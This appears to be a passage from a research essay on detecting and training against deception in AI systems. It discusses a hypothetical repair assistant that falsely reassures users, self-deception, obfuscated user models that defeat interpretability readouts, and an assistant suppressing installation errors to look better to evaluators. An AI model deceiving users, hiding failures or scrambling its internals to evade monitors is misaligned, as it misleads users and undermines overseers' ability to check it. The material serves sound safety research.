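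This account fits badly with CICERO's promise to defend England, which CICERO made after agreeing to the attack, though it may explain other betrayals. A skeptic could reply that a good planner compares possible betrayals in advance, so inspecting its plans would reveal them. In any case, this kind of deception should become less common as systems get better at predicting their own behavior, because a system that predicts it will often break its promises will also predict that those promises will mislead.

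In all these cases, the network might contain an accurate user model that didn't affect the output, and Mariven's definition then doesn't settle whether the output is deceptive. A fixed habit of this kind is easier to defeat than deception that adapts to each user, because it stops working once users learn to distrust it. The accuracy argument is strongest for systems that keep misleading different people over many steps as circumstances change.

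### Predictions spread over innocent steps

A system that does plan may never hold its whole prediction in one place. Suppose developers have trained a repair assistant to abandon any line of reasoning about leaving a user with a false belief. The assistant detects that replies describing a fault keep requests open for days. It classifies this as an ordinary delay and passes the problem to the planning routine it also uses to schedule visits. The routine represents the possible replies as points on a map, each labelled with how long a request usually stays open after that reply, and searches for the quickest route to a closed request. The route it finds includes the inspection sentence.

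No step in this process looks deceptive. Noticing delays and searching for quick routes are useful skills, and developers can't remove them without making the assistant worse at its job. But reassuring users does close requests faster, and a system that is good at discovering useful facts may discover this one in a way its developers didn't anticipate. The developers could extend the ban to the planning routine, but a ban broad enough to cover deception in a map of delays would probably interfere with harmless scheduling too.

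The assistant has accurate information about its users and uses it, so the problem is legibility. It is less clear whether the assistant predicts a belief that an evaluator could recover. The map records when requests close, and a user might close one out of relief or frustration. An evaluator who found the map would learn what the assistant expected users to do, but not what it expected them to believe.

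### When the system believes its own claim

The gap between the system's own belief and the predicted user belief can also close because the system's own belief becomes false. Suppose the repair assistant's estimate of a fault falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and it still expects the inspection sentence to move the user from 0.5 to 0.1. The user's expected surprisal now falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, so the sentence counts as honest, as it would for any estimate below about 0.27. The assistant's model of the user may still be accurate, used and legible, but the evaluator gets the wrong answer because the assistant's estimate of the fault is wrong.

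The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that something similar happens in people. He argued that natural selection may favor self-deception because people who believe their own false claims show fewer signs of lying. Critics question how much this would help, since people are poor at detecting lies and acting on false beliefs puts the believer at a disadvantage.

Philosophers also disagree about whether self-deception is literally deception. If it were, a person would have to know a claim is false while getting herself to believe it, and not notice she was doing so. Many philosophers avoid this paradox by treating the false belief as a side effect of wanting something to be true. Others say self-deception is still deception if the function of the behavior is to mislead, even if no one intends to.

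The paradox doesn't arise for an AI system, because the training process that changes its beliefs is separate from the system that holds them. The objection that false beliefs lead to bad decisions does apply, since a repair assistant that wrongly believes its customers' pumps are sound will order the wrong parts. The belief is therefore more likely to be false only when reassuring the user benefits the system than to be false all the time, and an evaluator could look for that inconsistency. If it exists, a definition based on benefit, such as Skyrms's, could still count the assistant's messages as deceptive.

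Williams and colleagues found a possible example of self-deception. They gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in before replying. Some of the reasoning was openly strategic, but most of it justified the behavior that training had rewarded, even though the models hadn't written out any reasoning during training. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The scratchpad doesn't show what the models believed, because it is another output and the models may just have written text that suited the answer.

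The shopping assistant provides evidence against self-deception. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability it gave each answer. They then defined a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief and its claim. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A high index therefore indicates indifference to the truth, not self-deception. After RLHF, the model claimed much more often that a feature was present even when it gave this a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true.

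The evidence is limited because an answer to a multiple-choice question is also an output. The assistant's instructions also often stated the facts about the product, which made a false belief less likely. Self-deception is more plausible on questions where the system has to weigh conflicting evidence.

### Accurate but illegible

A system could avoid all these failures and still have a user model that nobody can find. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's competition on eliciting latent knowledge suggested a way to recognize such a model. They were trying to avoid training a human simulator, a reporter that outputs what a person would believe. A human simulator has to reason much as a person does, so its internal calculations should be useful for predicting people.

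Researchers could test how useful a reporter is for predicting people by training a second model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations. They could also measure how much they have to change the reporter to make it predict people well, or compare its structure with that of a network that already predicts them well. Training would then penalize reporters that were too useful for predicting people.

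The test has to distinguish predicting people from answering questions well, because on easy questions a direct translator gives the same answers people would. Researchers could use questions people are unsure about, or ask the second model to predict how confident people say they are.

A related proposal, called mind-blindness, compares activations directly. Researchers first train a network to predict people's answers. They then train a detector to reconstruct that network's activations from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter whenever the detector succeeds. A dishonest reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting people, but it should be harder for it to simulate a person without leaving any trace in its activations.

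Someone judging deception could use the same test to find and label the user model instead of eliminating it. In the vault example, the test could help distinguish a neuron that represents the diamond from one that represents the guard's belief about it. If one of them helps predict how confident the guard says she is, it probably represents her belief.

The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample, a "deliberately obfuscated human simulator." Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but its inner workings are useless to anyone who examines them. Strong cryptographic obfuscation may be possible, but much simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals. The scrambled simulator would give the same answers, but its activations wouldn't help a second model predict people, because unscrambling them could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

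Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated. But if simulating a person is much simpler than translating what the system knows, even the scrambled simulator may be simpler than a direct translator, and training could favor it. More correct answers on cases that people can check would not rule it out, and Friedl and colleagues state this limit precisely in their theorems.

A scrambled user model would fail only on legibility, since the system could still use it to predict its user accurately and choose its outputs accordingly. The counterexample shows only that such a model is possible, because the competition asked for methods that work in the worst case. Ordinary training doesn't reward scrambling, which also uses some of a network's capacity. If nobody has tried to suppress a user model, it is more likely to be untidy than encrypted, and better tools may be able to read it. However,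 training a system against a readout can make that readout less reliable.

### Telling the failures apart

Researchers could distinguish most of these failures by studying an assistant that often sends the inspection sentence about faulty pumps. They could tell it something new about a user, such as that she once worked for a company that faked inspections. This information should be unlike anything in its training, so that the assistant can't rely on a familiar cue. If the assistant then finds another way to reassure her, some prediction about her is affecting its choice.

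They could then show the assistant the same evidence about the pump in a conversation where it would gain nothing by reassuring the user, such as one with a technician who is ordering parts. If it thinks a fault is much more likely there, its belief depends on what it stands to gain. The table gives the expected results and what a readout would show for the original user.

| Explanation | Does new information about the user change the message? | Estimate of a fault when reassurance pays | Estimate when it doesn't | Predicted user belief in the readout |
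|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, used and legible user model | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fixed habit | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | None, or one the assistant doesn't use |
| Prediction spread over several steps | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Self-deception | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Scrambled user model | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | None, or a wrong value |

These tests can't distinguish a scrambled user model from a prediction spread over several steps. In both cases, the assistant adapts to the user, but the readout misses the prediction the assistant is using. An evaluator who sees this pattern should stop relying on the readout, whichever explanation is correct.

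An unchanged message is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have predicted the user's reaction correctly and not acted on the prediction, as the belief-action gap in other models suggests. It may also have recognized the test. Comparing the estimates can fail too, because an assistant that has come to believe all pumps are sound will give a low estimate in both conversations. To detect that, researchers would have to check its estimates against pumps whose condition they know.

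Of these failures, fixed habits have the most experimental support, but they should explain less of the deception by systems that pursue longer plans with more varied people. The accuracy argument applies best to those systems, though it gives no reason to expect their user models to be easier to read.

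## Could a model of human belief taken from an AI system be used in training?

Developers could use a model of what people believe to train a system as well as to judge it. They could penalize every output that the system predicts will mislead its user, but training against a readout of those predictions can make the readout less reliable. The most developed scheme instead uses people's beliefs to interpret their feedback, because an evaluator rewards what she thinks happened, whether or not it did. The hardest step is building a model that reproduces the evaluator's misunderstandings. No full test of the scheme appears to have been published.

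### Rewarding what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF for evaluators who see only part of what an assistant does. In its model, an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the behavior with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her preferences as judgments of the actual behavior, so with enough feedback it selects the policy that looks best to her.

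The overestimation error of a sequence of events is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its actual value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short. Lang and colleagues use these to define two faults, comparing a policy with the best one available:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator.
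- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse. A PhD student might do this by spending a whole meeting proving how much work she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

Suppose the evaluator always sees the same thing when a given sequence of events occurs. Then a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults, compared with a best policy that looks worse.

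In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator reads only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 instead of 5. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the assistant stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5.

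Suppose CUDA installs half the time, and the evaluator considers the two explanations of a silent log equally likely. She values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and a visible failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes the outcome look 2 points better to her, although it is 1 point worse. The table shows the average value of each policy in this case and in another, where installation succeeds 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

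| Policy | Actual value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | Actual value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects a policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious evaluator would think it had hidden a failure. RLHF instead selects overjustification, where the assistant attempts a further installation that will probably fail, because the log will at least let the evaluator see that it hid nothing.

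Deceptive inflation depends on the evaluator's beliefs and on how much she values what she thinks happened. It can therefore occur when the assistant has no model of the user, a case Mariven's definition doesn't cover.

If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can look for values that would explain her preferences given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed, and the method found the best policy in three. It failed in the first case in the table because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from her preferences. Her preferences would be explained equally well if she placed a very high value on success with errors suppressed and a low value on ordinary success, and an assistant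 trained on those values would hide errors. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three settings where the method worked, and the researchers attribute that result to luck.

### Features and what the evaluator believes about them

This version represents a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which is far more than anyone keeps in mind. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replaced these sequences with features, the general properties of behavior that an evaluator cares about. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Some approved because the hand seemed to have grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

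A human belief model has four parts. It contains a set of features, and an ontology, λ, that gives the actual strength of each feature in each behavior. A feature belief function, ε, gives the strength the evaluator believes each feature has after seeing an observation. The last part is anything that developers already know about which values are possible. If R(ω) is the value the evaluator places on feature ω, the actual value of a behavior ξ and her feedback on an observation o are

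actual value = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

feedback = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

Both sums run over all the features and use the same values. Developers who know ε can work out R from the feedback and then use λ to calculate the actual value of any behavior.

In Lang and Forré's simplest example, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Nonlinear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
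|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together show that she values nonlinear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. The other two stories then show that she values rule-breaking at −2 and scariness at 1. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she will like any story.

Without story 3, nothing in her ratings would show how she feels about scary stories. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves undetermined the ambiguity. To find it, they take every change to R that leaves all the feedback the same and calculate its effect on the actual value of each behavior. A belief model is complete if none of these changes affects the actual values, which means the feedback determines them. Completeness is guaranteed if the actual features of every behavior are a weighted sum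 of the features the evaluator believed were present in her observations. Prior knowledge can also fill gaps. If developers knew that children value scariness and moral lessons equally strongly but in opposite directions, they wouldn't need story 3.

A model can be complete even if the evaluator is sometimes wrong. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 1 and a security vulnerability at −10. She rates a working program at 1 because she misses its vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities. But suppose she does notice one in a second working program, and rates it −9. Developers who know what she noticed can infer the correct value of −10, even though she still misjudges the first program. Without a model of her beliefs, they would have two programs with the same features but ratings of 1 and −9, and fitting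 the average of −4 would give a penalty of only 5.

### When one belief model covers another

Nobody has a complete list of the features that an evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore ask when developers can use a different belief model in place of the evaluator's. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of actual values and feedback that the other allows. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, developers can use it to infer the actual values without identifying her features.

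A covering model may make distinctions that the evaluator doesn't, and these can add ambiguity. In one example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and doesn't care about its orientation. A model that tracks exact positions covers the evaluator's model, but it leaves some ambiguity unless developers also specify that rotated and mirrored positions have equal value.

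A model is guaranteed to cover the evaluator's model if each of her model's features is a weighted sum of its own features. The same weights must work for both the features actually present and the ones she believes are present.

### Building the belief model from a neural network

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, in four steps:

1. Give a capable network the complete record of a behavior, and treat its activations as the features. This is the full-view network.
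2. Give an adapted version of the network only what the evaluator saw. This is the evaluator network, and it should share her misunderstandings.
3. Train a linear probe on the evaluator network's activations to predict her feedback.
4. Apply the same probe to the full-view network's activations, and use the result as the reward in training.

Suppose a reviewer rates a repair assistant's replies without seeing its diagnostic data. She approves of "it passed its last inspection" because she thinks the pump is sound and the customer is right to feel reassured. If the evaluator network represents the situation the same way, the probe learns to reward justified reassurance. The full-view network receives the diagnostic data and represents a fault, so the reply gets a low score.

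The proposal has to meet two conditions. One is that the same translation turns the full-view network's activations into the actual features and the evaluator network's activations into the features the evaluator believes are present. Developers never have to find this translation, but it has to exist. The best evidence that it might exist comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that convert activations into a longer list of features that people can often interpret.

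The other condition is that the evaluator network's activations must be varied enough to make the model complete. For every harmful feature that could occur, the evaluator must sometimes believe it is present. The scheme can tolerate people missing most examples of a harm, but it can't learn the value of a harm that nobody ever recognizes.

Lang and Forré also assume that evaluators can give numerical scores. If evaluators instead choose between pairs of behaviors, their choices determine the scores only up to an added constant. This uncertainty is usually harmless, but ordinary network activations could turn it into an error in the actual values.

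### Three ways to imitate an evaluator

The simplest option is to use the same network for both roles and show one copy only what the evaluator saw. Lang and Forré suggest this for early experiments in which evaluators lack information but not understanding. This procedure is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the evaluator's observations while it learns from her feedback.

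This option is the easiest to test, but a network may interpret missing information differently from a person. After training on thousands of installation logs, the network might treat a silent log as a sign of a hidden error when the evaluator suspects nothing. This option also doesn't help when a reviewer sees the whole program but misses a flaw. Such cases will become more common as systems become more capable than their evaluators.

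To make a network imitate a human evaluator's lack of understanding, developers could add a prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator," or fine-tune the network to think like one. Lang and Forré doubt that getting a network to imitate a person in its outputs also changes its internal representations. Probes can sometimes detect that a statement is false even when the model asserts it. But when other researchers trained a network to predict people's behavior in experiments, its activations also helped predict those people's brain activity during the same tasks.

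The doubt is serious because the scheme depends on activations. Suppose a reviewer misses a vulnerability, and the prompted network outputs that the code is safe while its activations still represent the vulnerability. The probe will associate her high rating with the vulnerability and learn to reward it. A separate representation of what the reviewer thinks, like those researchers have found for story characters, wouldn't solve this. The probe has to work on both networks, so her false belief must appear in the activations in the same form as a fact would.

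Later evidence also suggests that a prompt won't be enough. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave language models historical personas and used truth probes to test statements that people of the period believed. Prompting, examples in the prompt, and persona fine-tuning all produced convincing personas without substantially changing the models' internal representation of truth. Deeper character training did change it, most clearly in the larger model. This evidence is indirect, because a historical persona differs from a reviewer who overlooks a bug.

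Developers who choose heavier training would have to check how deeply it has instilled the evaluator's view. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes suitable tests for beliefs that researchers have trained into a model with invented documents. The tests check whether the model states the belief when asked, whether the belief affects indirectly related tasks, and whether it survives challenges.

The last option, using an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the network saved before training finished), is the least convincing of the three. An earlier checkpoint would be less capable, so it might miss the same things as the evaluator, but there is little reason to expect its blind spots to match a human's. A partly trained network might recognize an obscure software flaw but misunderstand an ordinary conversation. Its activations may also represent features differently from the finished network's, so a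 probe trained on one might not work on the other.

### What researchers have tested

Lang and Forré call the construction of the evaluator network their "most precarious assumption." They suggest training a sparse autoencoder on the full-view network, applying it to the evaluator network, and checking whether the resulting features match what people believe. They also suggest training the probe only on cases where the evaluator network is known to model people correctly, which would include cases that people misjudge in predictable ways.

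Existing experiments test related ideas. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, used a listener model in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that such methods need hand-specified belief states, which don't carry over to open-ended tasks. This objection applies less to Lang and Forré's proposal because it takes its features from a network.

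Li and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't use a belief model. A monitor reads the complete record of what an agent did and describes any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks the description and, if it is correct, rewards the monitor and penalizes the agent. In experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this beat the strongest competing method by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. The improvement persisted when the monitor was less capable than the agent. However, the method depends on evidence that the verifier can assess, so facts that nobody can check are still difficult to judge.

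Evaluators can also be wrong about the future. A customer may rate a reply highly and regret the rating when the pump breaks down a month later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as separate from partial observation and addresses it by simulating the later consequences before collecting feedback. A perfect model of what the customer believed had already happened would not correct a bad prediction of those consequences.

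### Why the system's own user model is a poor substitute

The evaluator network is a listener model, even if it starts as a copy of the system in training, because researchers adapt it to match a person. A developer could avoid this work by using the system's own user model, but interpreting feedback requires knowing what the evaluator actually believed, and the user model may be wrong about that. Such errors don't matter when judging deception, which depends on what the system expected the user to believe.

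The CUDA example shows how an inaccurate user model could mislead training. The evaluator rates a silent log at −2 because she thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. Suppose developers know that stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but take her suspicion from the assistant's user model, which puts it at 90%. They would then infer from her rating that a hidden failure is worth about −2.3 instead of −5. Because that is better than the −4 for a visible failure, training would still reward the assistant for hiding errors. The same would happen with any estimate above 60%. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in a belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values, but their proof applies only where the correct model would leave no ambiguity.

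A deceptive assistant could benefit from a user model that exaggerates people's suspicion. Developers can get better information about people's beliefs by asking evaluators what they thought had happened.

A deceptive system would also violate some of the scheme's other assumptions. The full-view network must receive a complete record, which Lang and Forré admit may be unrealistic in complex environments, and a system could take harmful actions outside whatever developers record. The network must also represent what really happened. If it is part of the system in training, the system can earn more reward by changing its activations instead of its behavior. A separate, fixed network avoids that incentive, but it has to interpret the behavior of a system that may be more capable than it is.

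Lang and colleagues' original analysis also assumes that the assistant affects what evaluators see only through what it does in the environment. It leaves out cases like their example of an AI system that manages someone's investments and falsely tells them the investments are growing. Lang and Forré's version allows observations of any kind, so it could include the system's own statements. The evaluator network would then have to predict how people interpret text that a capable system may have chosen because it misleads them.
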